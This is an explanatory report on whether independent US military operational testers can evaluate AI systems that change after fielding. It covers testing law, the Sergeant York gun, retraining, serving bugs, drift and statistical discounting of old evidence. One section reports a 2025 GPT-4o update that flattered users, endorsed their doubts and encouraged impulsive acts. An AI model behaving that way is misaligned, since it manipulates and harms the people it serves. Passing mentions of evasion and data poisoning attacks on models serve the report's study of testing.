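# Can independent operational testers evaluate AI systems that change after fielding?

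## How military testing is divided and why the testers are independent

An armed force tests and evaluates a weapon to find out what it can do before buying it in quantity and issuing it to units. The United States divides this work into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, the contractor and the programme office (the government team that manages the purchase) look for faults and check the system against its design. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers, sailors or aircrew use the system in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. An organisation outside the programme judges whether the system is effective, meaning that it accomplishes its mission, and suitable, meaning that it is reliable, safe and simple enough for a unit to maintain.

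In section 139 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, Congress defined operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The requirement for typical users matters because a contractor's engineer can often get good results from a machine that a tired nineteen-year-old cannot.

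This arrangement developed around guns, ships and aircraft, whose designs are mostly settled before the last big test. Software that contains a machine-learning model often keeps changing after units have begun to use it, because its developers update or retrain it. The conditions in which it is used change too. Whether an independent tester can still give a useful verdict on such a system depends on how the present arrangement divides the work and on what the people who designed that arrangement assumed.

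### The path of one weapon

Suppose the Army wants a new air-defence gun. The contractor's engineers and the Army's developmental testers first measure its range, rate of fire and radar reach against the figures in the contract. The programme pays for this as part of development, and the programme office decides what to repair. The office also writes the master plan for later testing, including its thresholds and decision points. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of practice in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), aircraft testers have traditionally kept developmental and operational testing separate. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental testers.

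Meanwhile, the factory builds a small first batch, which the Pentagon calls low-rate initial production. Guns from this batch traditionally go to the initial operational test, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An operational test agency, separate from the programme office, runs the test. Each military department has one: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and a corresponding centre in the Air Force. Soldiers from an ordinary unit crew the gun, and friendly aircraft stand in for enemy aircraft.

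For major programmes, Congress set the rules for this test in section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The agency may not begin until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian Pentagon official, has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The Director also decides how many guns the testers need. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except to operate, maintain or support the gun as the Pentagon intends them to do in war. A contractor that helped develop the gun may not help choose the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count.

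The test is funded from the gun's own budget, so a programme that is short of money has to pay for a test that may get it cancelled. The Director's power to reject underfunded test plans is the main safeguard against programmes spending too little on testing.

Before mass production the gun must also undergo live-fire testing, a narrower test of what happens when an enemy hits it. Under section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, testers fire the munitions an enemy would probably use at a vehicle loaded with the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat, and focus mainly on harm to the crew. For a new missile or shell, they test lethality instead by firing it at realistic targets. The programme pays for these tests too. The Secretary of Defense may waive them if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain how the department will assess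 the weapon instead.

After the operational test, the Director writes a report giving an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the gun is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the defence committees of Congress. The committees must receive exactly the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments. The department may not decide on full-rate production, when the factory builds guns by the hundred, until the report has been delivered.

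The Director cannot veto a purchase, so the department's leaders may buy a weapon despite an adverse report. However, the department cannot make the final production decision until the Director has completed the report and Congress has received it.

Some testing continues after the gun is fielded, or handed over to military units for real use. The National Academies describe two later milestones in the Air Force: initial operating capability, when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and full operational capability, when the system can perform all its intended missions and its testing and development are complete. Years may pass between them, and follow-on testing takes up part of that time. The service's testers check whether repairs have worked, try functions that were not ready for the initial test, and examine later modifications. For a major programme, the Director must approve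 the plan for any further operational test, but section 4171 contains no general requirement to hold one after an upgrade. The service and the programme mostly decide between themselves whether to test again and how to pay for it.

### The Pentagon test office

The Director's staff form the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, here called the Pentagon test office. The services' agencies run the tests, while the office sets policy, reviews plans, sends observers, analyses results and reports on them.

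The current section 139 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, guarantees the Director's independence. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and may dismiss the Director but must give Congress the reasons. The Director may give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval, may see every record the work requires, and is independent of everyone in the department who is responsible for buying weapons. The Director must send Congress an annual report by 31 January.

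Subsection (d) separates the two kinds of testing within the Pentagon by barring the Director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. A separate office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for that work. Both offices grew out of a single test directorate, according to Defense AT&L (2014), a magazine for the Pentagon's acquisition workforce. A reorganisation in June 1999 moved most of the resources to the operational side and nearly eliminated the developmental office, which a 2009 law restored.

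Congress last amended section 139 in December 2025, months after cuts that, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), removed about 74 per cent of the Pentagon test office's staff. The Secretary must now request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and the Director may hire federally funded research centres to help. But the office's first listed duty is now to ensure that operational testing supports "the objectives of the defense acquisition system", even though the office is supposed to be independent of that system.

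### Why Congress wanted an outsider

The argument for a separate tester is older than the office. In July 1969 President Richard Nixon and his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, appointed a Blue Ribbon Defense Panel to examine how the Department of Defense worked. Its chairman, Gilbert Fitzhugh, noted in the panel's *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) that the President had picked mostly people unfamiliar with the department to get a fresh look.

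The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel printed its research staff's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970) as an appendix, without necessarily endorsing it. The staff, who consulted more than sixty people with experience of operational testing, distinguished it from "functional" testing. Functional testing shows whether equipment meets the technical terms of its contract, while operational testing shows whether it can do its job under the stresses of combat, when operated by its eventual users alongside other equipment. The staff saw a "disturbing (and apparently increasing) tendency" to accept success in functional tests as proof that equipment would work in combat. They called a system that functions perfectly but cannot cope with the enemy of its day "worse than useless".

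They also found that operational testing worked best when the testing organisation reported directly to the chief of its service and belonged to neither the developer nor the user, but that considerable forces within the services resisted such independence. They recommended a civilian-led testing group in the Secretary's office with a substantial budget of its own. The presidential science advisers they quoted had asked for the same thing, because testing within a service competed with new equipment for money. Congress eventually created the independent office but left the main operational tests to be funded from the budgets of the weapons under test.

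Senator William Roth based his case for independent testing on incentives. In his opening statement at a hearing on 23 June 1983, partly reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he argued that a weapons project gathers its own momentum. He said the contractor wants to reach production as fast as possible, and so do the officers and civilians in the Pentagon, "because their names, their reputations are at stake". Roth did not accuse anyone of fraud, and he thought the desire for speed had many benefits as long as somebody outside the project checked what the weapon could do.

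A second complaint was that Congress did not get full test results. In testimony that same month, GAO told Congress that the data sheets the Pentagon used to send it test information still omitted results, conclusions and known weaknesses. GAO supported the bill to create a Director. The law addresses both complaints. It answers Roth's worry about motives by creating a separate official, and GAO's worry about filtering by requiring that Congress receive the same report as the Secretary.

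The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office. The law is dated 24 September 1983 and took effect that November. It soon drew opposition, and in December 1995 a House-Senate conference committee was considering its repeal. Senator David Pryor, who had written the law with Roth and others, defended it on the Senate floor (Congressional Record, 1995), and the office survived.

### The Sergeant York

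The Sergeant York air-defence gun showed what the new office was for. It had twin 40-millimetre barrels, a radar, a fire-control computer and a crew of three. The Army wanted 614 of them, for $4.04 billion, to protect its forward troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. The gun failed early tests before the 1983 law and is often listed among the scandals behind it, but its decisive test came after the law passed.

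The fullest account is GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). The Army started the programme in February 1977 and planned to field the gun within six and a half years. To save time, it chose proven components, limited government supervision and planned only a short combined test before production. In May 1981 it gave Ford Aerospace a contract with three yearly production options at fixed prices. The options came due on set dates, regardless of how the gun had performed in tests.

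GAO told Congress in September 1984 that a check test begun in November 1981 had shown that the contractor had not fixed the faults found during the competition. The Army also cancelled a seven-month reliability test because the prototypes were not ready for it. It still exercised the first two options, for 146 guns. The fixed prices had kept costs steady, but GAO concluded that they also put pressure on officials to proceed on schedule to avoid losing a good bargain. In September 1984 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger postponed further production until he had seen the results of new tests.

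He received two sets of test results in August 1985. In the six-month developmental test, the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the testers checked. Army evaluators regarded seven of the 22 failures as particularly significant, including those in target detection and survival against certain countermeasures. The operational test, which ended in June, was the first attempt to see how the gun performed on a realistic battlefield. The Army judged that the gun, despite its shortcomings, had performed significantly better than the weapon it was to replace. But the Director of the Pentagon test office judged it a marginal improvement over other available weapons, ineffective in its mission, and unsuitable for combat because it was too often out of order.

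Weinberger accepted the Director's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. He said the gun, also known as DIVAD, offered only "marginal improvements" and was "not worth the additional cost", The Christian Science Monitor reported in *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). By then the Army had received 64 guns and the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion, according to Time.

The contractor's warranty covered only one of the two standards. Ford Aerospace had to correct any defect that kept the gun from meeting its specifications in a controlled developmental test. It had no obligation under the warranty if the gun met those specifications but then failed in bad weather, on rough terrain or under enemy jamming.

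Some people thought the final test was unfair. Stars and Stripes (1985), the armed forces' newspaper, reported that pilots playing Russians had been allowed to hover up to six kilometres from their targets, beyond the gun's effective reach. The Army had argued that Soviet pilots could not hit anything from that distance in the cloud and hills of Europe, but Pentagon officials overruled it. The objection has some force, since Weinberger named the gun's failure against distant helicopters as a major reason for cancelling it. But it does not explain the gun's poor availability, which would have been as bad at any range.

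The case also supports the 1983 law less than it seems to. The Army had decided to produce the gun before the law existed, and decision-makers received information about its performance in battle only in the fourth year of production. GAO pointed out that the new rule requires testing before the full production decision but not before the first, low-rate batch. A programme on the same hurried schedule could still build its early guns before anyone had tried them in realistic conditions.

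### Models that learn from data

The Sergeant York's computer followed instructions that engineers had written, whereas a machine-learning model is software that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Such a model can be written as a function f(x, w), where x is the input, such as an aerial photograph, and w is the model's parameters, a list of numbers that may run to millions or billions. During training, a computer repeatedly applies the function to photographs that people have already labelled "tank" or "truck", measures how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like. When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the parameters, and the model can then label new photographs.

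Retraining means running the training procedure again with new or additional examples, starting either from scratch or from the existing numbers. This produces a new list, w′, and so a new model, even if its name, screen and hardware stay the same. The developers may have wanted only to correct some mistakes with snow-covered vehicles, but the model uses the same numbers for every photograph, so its answers on desert scenes may change too.

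An AI system combines a model like this with ordinary software, sensors and controls. In this report, "version" means one fixed combination of model, surrounding software, settings and hardware, so changing any of them creates a new version.

The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Developers therefore repeatedly monitor performance, collect data from the field, retrain and evaluate the model, and send out the new version. The committee concluded that the Air Force's test processes, which clearly separate developmental from operational testing, had worked well for most weapons for seventy years but fail when applied to AI. It had little military experience to support such a strong conclusion. The few military cases it knew, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, had entered service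 as additions to systems already in the field, outside the usual acquisition process. The committee based its argument mainly on how developers build such models and on commercial practice with self-driving cars.

### Four assumptions

Four assumptions hold the arrangement together, and a changing AI system puts pressure on all of them.

By law the Director gives an opinion on "the items or components actually tested", so Congress has to assume that the opinion also holds for the items that units will receive. This is a small assumption for guns built on one production line from one set of drawings. Congress has already recognised one exception. Since 1987 the live-fire rules have required new tests when the Secretary determines that an upgrade is likely to significantly affect a system's survivability or a munition's lethality. Section 4171 has no matching clause for upgrades that affect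 how well a system performs its mission.

Operational testing relies on test conditions resembling actual use. The dispute over six kilometres was about whether they did, and it concerned a gun that stayed the same. The panel's staff had warned in 1970 that estimates of the battlefield change during a long development, and that testers must use the most likely conditions of use, even where these differ from the original design requirements. The problem is greater for a learned model, because its competence depends on how closely the scenes it encounters resemble those it was trained on.

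Developmental and operational testing can be separated, though Pentagon policy already encourages the two groups of testers to share plans and data. The ban on giving the Director responsibility for developmental testing rests on the assumption that developers at some point hand over a finished system. A model that returns to its developers every few weeks has no obvious handover point.

The law requires the Director's report to come before the final decision to go beyond low-rate production. The staff of 1970 thought it "improbable" that operational testing could settle whether to start production unless the Pentagon radically changed how it acquired weapons. The law does not guarantee this order for earlier decisions. If the department decides to put a major system into operational use sooner, the report may follow "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The sequence also depends on manufacturing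 taking time. Between the first sixty guns and the next five hundred, there is time to hold a test, write a report and cancel a contract, but a retrained model needs no production line and can go to every unit with a suitable connection on the day its developers finish it.

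## How an AI system's behaviour changes after fielding

Retraining is the most obvious reason a fielded AI system may stop behaving as it did in its operational test. There are four others: engineers may change the software around the model, the model may keep learning during use, the conditions the system meets may change, and its operators or the enemy may act differently towards it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a handbook for government test teams, groups most of these changes under "performance drift", which it defines as any divergence between performance in the field and in the test, whether it comes from changed inputs, learning or frequent software updates. That definition is too broad for a tester who has to decide whether an old result still holds. Different people are in a position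 to notice each kind of change, and only some kinds show up in a version number.

A little more notation helps to separate them. Take an image recogniser f(x, w), where x is a photograph and w the model's parameters. Let y be the right answer, P(x) the share of photographs of each kind in actual use, and P(y|x) the probability that y is the right answer for photograph x. The share of answers that the recogniser gets right is then

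accuracy = Σ P(x) × P(y = f(x, w) | x), summed over every kind of photograph.

In other words, the chance of a right answer for each kind of photograph is multiplied by how often that kind turns up, and the results are added. An operational test estimates this sum once, for one f, one w and one set of conditions. Retraining, new surrounding software and learning in use all change the function. Drift, in the narrower sense used here, changes the probabilities. Operators and enemies can change them too, and operators also decide what happens to the model's answers.

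### A new or retrained model

Retraching a model changes its parameters even when developers reuse the same data. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, point out that training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, which makes results hard to reproduce. The Pentagon test office, where one of the co-authors works, has rules for AI systems that require testers to allow for the same training data producing different models (Department of Defense, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, 2024).

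A developer knows when it has retrained a model, but users often see only a product name that covers many versions. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tried to measure such changes from outside the developer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reports that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 per cent in OpenAI's March version to 10 per cent in its June version. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and that the test counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct. The drop was therefore weak evidence of lost skill, but it could still matter in a military system, where another program may have to read the model's output and a few unexpected characters may be enough to stop that program.

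OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a developer's own account of a worse case. The company had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. For each update, its engineers try many small training adjustments separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it.

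OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

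Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model, which are fixed sets of questions on matters such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update.

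OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on a Thursday. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore an earlier model, which took about a day. Someone who used "GPT-4o" throughout that week could have dealt with three different systems.

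The trial with real users was the check closest to an operational test, but its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the model. The experts who had spent time with the model came closest to catching the fault, but their complaint was vague. A military tester with a fixed list of measures could also measure the wrong thing.

### The same model in different surroundings

Changes to how a model is set up or run can alter its answers while the model keeps its name. A large language model gets a system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It may use tools such as a search engine, and it runs on servers whose software chooses each next word from the model's probabilities. A recogniser on a drone has to fit on a small computer, so engineers may compress it, for instance by storing each parameter with fewer digits. The Pentagon test office's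 manual requires evaluators to consider the possible effects of compressing or converting a model for a different platform.

An unchanged model file does not by itself show that a system's behaviour has stayed the same. In April 2024 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. The company's Jason Clinton replied, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), that the model file "never changes and is immutable once loaded" and that every server ran exactly the same software. He could not see "anywhere where drift could happen".

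He may well have been right at the time. But in August and September 2025, three faults in the serving software made Claude's answers worse, as Anthropic later explained. By then the company was running Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needed its own adjustments.

The first fault began on 5 August. According to a condensed copy of the company's technical account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for a coming feature that would let it handle much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, a figure also reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure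 Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a user who had one bad answer was likely to get more.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The third involved a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. The serving software used an approximate method to find the most probable next words quickly, and a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the cause. The effects varied with the operations that ran before and after, and with whether debugging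 tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It opened the incident only in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began.

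The models kept their names throughout. Testing through one supplier would also have shown little about how the models behaved through the others. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 per cent through Google's, so a tester using either service would have seen almost no sign of it.

A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

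- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. It told users, but many found the tool less intelligent, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and the model went on working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.
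- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a drop of 3 per cent.

Claude Code has its own version numbers, and Anthropic could identify exactly which releases contained the last two fixes. But someone who tested the model directly, through the interface that Anthropic sells to programmers, would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in the product built around the model. A military programme that records only the name of its model would likewise have no record of such changes. It must also record the prompt, settings, serving software and hardware so that testers can tell whether the fielded system is the one that passed.

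### Learning during use

Unlike a frozen model, a system that keeps learning adjusts its parameters in the field. After each new input or batch of inputs, it compares its answers with some form of feedback and changes its parameters slightly.

In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) count learning after fielding among the special difficulties of testing these systems, even when it benefits the user. The Department of Defense also warns in its guidebook that machine-learning systems can continue to learn during operation, and that testers would then have to recheck worst-case as well as average performance.

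When a system keeps learning in the field, its version number identifies only the model it started with. If each of a battalion's forty vehicles learns from its own patrols, the battalion soon has forty different models, none of which is the one the testers evaluated. No engineer chose the individual changes, so nobody may know about them. The developer can reconstruct them only if the vehicles save their parameters at intervals. A tester would have to evaluate the learning procedure itself, including how much it can change the model and what kinds of experience would make the model worse.

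People sometimes say that a system learns in the field when they mean the more controlled cycle that the National Academies described, in which developers retrain the system. The system still benefits from experience, but retraining produces a finished version that somebody can test.

A chatbot with a memory can change its behaviour after fielding even though its parameters stay frozen. The product stores information from earlier conversations and adds it to the model's input in later ones, so two people using the same version can get different behaviour. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

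### Drift

Drift is a change in P(x) or in P(y|x) while the system itself stays the same.

An invented example shows what a change in P(x) can do. Suppose a recogniser labels vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent of the time in snow. If s is the share of its use that takes place in snow, then

accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.60 × s = 0.95 − 0.35s.

The testers try the recogniser where snow makes up 20 per cent of use, and its accuracy is 88 per cent. The unit then moves north, where snow makes up 60 per cent of use, and accuracy falls to 74 per cent. If the requirement was 85 per cent, the recogniser passed its test but now fails, although its parameters have not changed. Its accuracy fell below the requirement when snow exceeded about 29 per cent of use.

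The old test is still useful here if the testers reported results for clear and snowy conditions separately. Anyone can then put the new share of snow into the formula and get 74 per cent without another trial, which would be impossible with only the overall figure of 88 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the snow in the north is like the snow in the test, and it is no help in a desert if the testers never tried the recogniser on sand.

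A change in P(y|x) is harder to deal with, because the photographs look the same but the right answers are different. Suppose that 90 per cent of the armoured carriers of a certain type in an area belong to the enemy, and that the recogniser labels all of them hostile. It is right nine times out of ten. Then an ally takes delivery of the same carrier, and the enemy's share falls to 50 per cent. The recogniser still labels them all hostile and is now wrong half the time. Adjusting the old test results for the new mix of photographs would not reveal this, because the labels in the old test are out of date.

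Snow or the equipment an ally has received can affect the recogniser's performance without any change to its version number. Soldiers know when it is snowing, and a headquarters knows what the ally has received, but they may not realise that these things affect the recogniser. The developer would realise, but may be the last to hear about them.

### Operators and adversaries

An enemy has every reason to look for a recogniser's weak points. Once enemy crews discover that the recogniser does badly in snow, they can move when it snows or cover their vehicles in white netting. Like a change in the weather, this changes P(x) in the formula, but the enemy deliberately shifts use towards the inputs on which the model fails. Average accuracy in a test is then a poor guide to performance in the field, and worst-case performance matters more.

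In the Pentagon test office's manual, the Department of Defense requires live-fire testers to include evasion and data poisoning in their testing. Evasion means deceiving a system through what it sees or reads, and poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use to train or test it. Regular retraining gives an enemy more chances to poison a model, because some of the new training data comes from places where the enemy can arrange what the cameras record. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite laboratory work in which researchers fooled an image classifier with changes to images that people could not detect. Well-documented cases of enemies using such attacks against a fielded military system are hard to find, so the size of the danger is a matter of judgement.

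Operators also adapt, and this can matter as much as a change of model. Suppose the recogniser makes 12 errors in every 100 answers, and a soldier who checks an answer catches three quarters of the errors. If the soldier checks every answer, three errors get through. If the soldier checks only half the answers after a month of mostly good results, seven or eight errors get through. Experience can also help. A crew that has learned to distrust the recogniser in snow will check its answers in those conditions and save time in others.

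Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that operators will trust an AI system too much or too little. Operators are tempted to defer to a language model that produces fluent recommendations with coordinates and a ranked list of targets. If they have learned that it fails in ways nobody has explained to them, they bypass it. Either way, the system the unit uses in practice differs from the one the testers watched. A commander may notice this change in use, but the enemy is the first to know about its own adaptations. The version number stays the same in both cases.

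### Which changes are common in military systems

There seems to be no public count of how often each kind of change happens to fielded military systems. The available evidence is mostly the opinion of people close to the subject. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish the narrow AI systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which "do one task and stay fixed", from generative models, which "do many tasks and change constantly". If they are right, the main dangers for the older systems are drift and adaptation, and generative models also face frequent changes to the model and its surrounding software.

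The Pentagon's developmental testing office gives a different impression. Its undated web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes machine-learning systems as "designed to be continuously evolving" and fixed configurations for testing as "a thing of the past". Both descriptions could be true if "evolving" mostly means that developers keep issuing new versions. However, the office gives no examples, and its statement looks too sweeping as a description of older equipment.

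Systems that themselves learn in use are probably rare. Chandrasekaran and colleagues and the guidebook describe what such systems can do, which does not show how many do it. The Pentagon test office's manual does provide for systems that learn from the data they operate on, and it requires test plans to state how often models are trained, including during test events. But its procedures concentrate on supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and it instructs testers to use the main test data "when intended learning is complete", which makes sense only if learning normally stops before the test.

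Changes to models and software are the more pressing problem, because generative models have moved quickly into combat use. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In May the Pentagon increased from one to eight the number of companies authorised to supply such models to its most highly classified networks. Each company has its own update schedule, and the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

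The commercial incidents apply only partly to these networks. A military customer can insist on a frozen copy of a model, which would have kept out an update like the one in April 2025. It would not have prevented a routing error or a compiler bug, because both arise in the software that runs the model. The test office's manual, which the Pentagon issued in December 2024, offers little help with either problem because it excluded generative AI until the relevant test procedures had matured.

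## What a test of one version says about the next

Suppose operational testers have finished testing an image recogniser for a drone, and a month later the developers deliver a new version. The testers can disregard the old results and run a full operational test on every update, or they can assume that the old results still hold. Statisticians have developed several approaches between these two. How much they help depends on what the testers can safely assume about the change.

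### Thirty missions without a failure

A short test leaves a good deal of doubt even about a version that never changes. Suppose the first version flies 30 missions without a failure. If it fails in a share p of its missions, and no mission influences another, the probability of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)^30. The testers look for the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

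(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 9.5 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but 30 missions without a failure are too few to rule out a recogniser that fails almost one time in ten. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of missions. The testers would need 59 missions without a failure to lower the bound to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent. A single failure among the original 30 would raise the bound to about 15 per cent.

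Testers with small budgets often settle for less certainty. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) reports that its panel often heard that everyone knew the proper risk of error was 5 or 10 per cent, but that a lack of resources forced operational testers to accept 20. At 20 per cent, the same 30 missions give a bound of 5.2 per cent. This bound is lower because the testers have accepted a greater chance of error, not because the recogniser has improved.

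The bound also applies only to the mix of missions tested. If 18 of the 30 missions took place over desert and 12 over snow, the bound is 15 per cent for desert alone and 22 per cent for snow alone. The panel gave the example of a system that hits every target in three scenarios but only 20 per cent in a fourth, and so meets an 80 per cent requirement on average.

### Discounting the old evidence

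Nobody has flown a new version when it arrives, so testers have only the data from the old version's missions. One way to reuse that data is the power prior, which medical statisticians use to borrow data from earlier clinical trials. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000, according to *From priors to performance* (2026), an overview of such methods.

The method belongs to Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, and updates it with new data. The likelihood of a set of results is their probability at each possible failure rate. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old results to a power w between 0 and 1:

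updated belief about p ∝ L(new results | p) × L(old results | p)^w × initial prior(p).

A weight of 1 counts the old missions the same as new ones, and a weight of 0 ignores them. With a weight of 0.2, the likelihood of 30 successes without a failure, (1 − p)^30, is raised to the power 0.2 and becomes (1 − p)^6. The 30 old missions now count as six, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 per cent. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* gives the same rule for patients: the effective number of old patients is the weight multiplied by the size of the old study. The 39 per cent figure assumes an initial prior that adds nothing. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, acts like one extra success and gives 35 per cent.

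The weight given to the earlier version's results also determines how much new testing is needed. Suppose the requirement is an upper bound of 10 per cent on the failure rate. Meeting it without counting any earlier results takes 29 missions with no failures.

| Weight on the 30 old missions | They count as | Upper bound before any new mission | New clean missions needed for a 10 per cent bound |
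|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 12% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 18% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 39% | 23 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 29 |

Giving the old evidence a weight of 0.8 therefore requires five new missions, while a weight of 0.2 requires 23. Suppose the update has introduced a fault, and the new version fails one mission in five, twice the rate the bound allows. A tester who wrongly used a weight of 0.8 would still pass it about 33 per cent of the time, because that is its chance of completing five missions without a failure. Its chance of completing 23 is less than 1 per cent.

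Frequent updates discount earlier evidence repeatedly. If every version flies five clean missions and each update multiplies the value of all earlier evidence by w, the evidence behind the current version approaches 5 + 5w + 5w² + …, or 5/(1 − w) missions. That is 25 missions and a bound of 11 per cent at w = 0.8, but only about six missions and a bound of 38 per cent at w = 0.2. Once the total nears this limit, further years of clean results barely improve the bound, because each update removes about as much evidence as the new missions add.

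Discounting earlier test data does not correct its bias. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) reports that systems typically reach their first failure two to four times sooner in operational tests than in developmental ones. Suppose 100 developmental missions produced five failures. At a weight of 0.2, they count as one failure in 20 missions, which is still a failure rate of 5 per cent. If the rate in operational use is three times as high, the discounted estimate is as wrong as the original, though its stated uncertainty is wider.

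### Choosing the weight

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* acknowledges that the main criticism of the power prior has been the difficulty of choosing the weight. One response is to give the weight its own prior and estimate the weight from the data, along with the failure rate. Analysts hope the weight will then be higher the more closely the new results resemble the old ones.

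A weight learned from the data can discount old results too much. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives an ideal weight of 1 when old and new data agree completely, but Pawel, Aust and Held proved in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) that weights learned this way never reach 1. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023), Shen and colleagues proved for a broad family of models that, with enough data, the weight falls to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and does not settle at 1 even if they agree.

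After only a few missions, the weight mostly reflects what the analyst assumed at the start, because so little data hardly changes it. Suppose the analyst starts with a flat prior for the failure rate and treats all weights from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that the average weight is 0.50. Five missions by the new version without a failure would raise the average only to 0.56, and one failure in the five would lower it only to 0.43. Even an endless run of missions without a failure would not raise it above 0.66.

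The remaining option is to set the weight by judgement. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) lists expert opinion, obtained in advance, as one of the usual methods. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* points out that such a number is hard to get from experts. Few engineers could explain why a change deserved a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.4.

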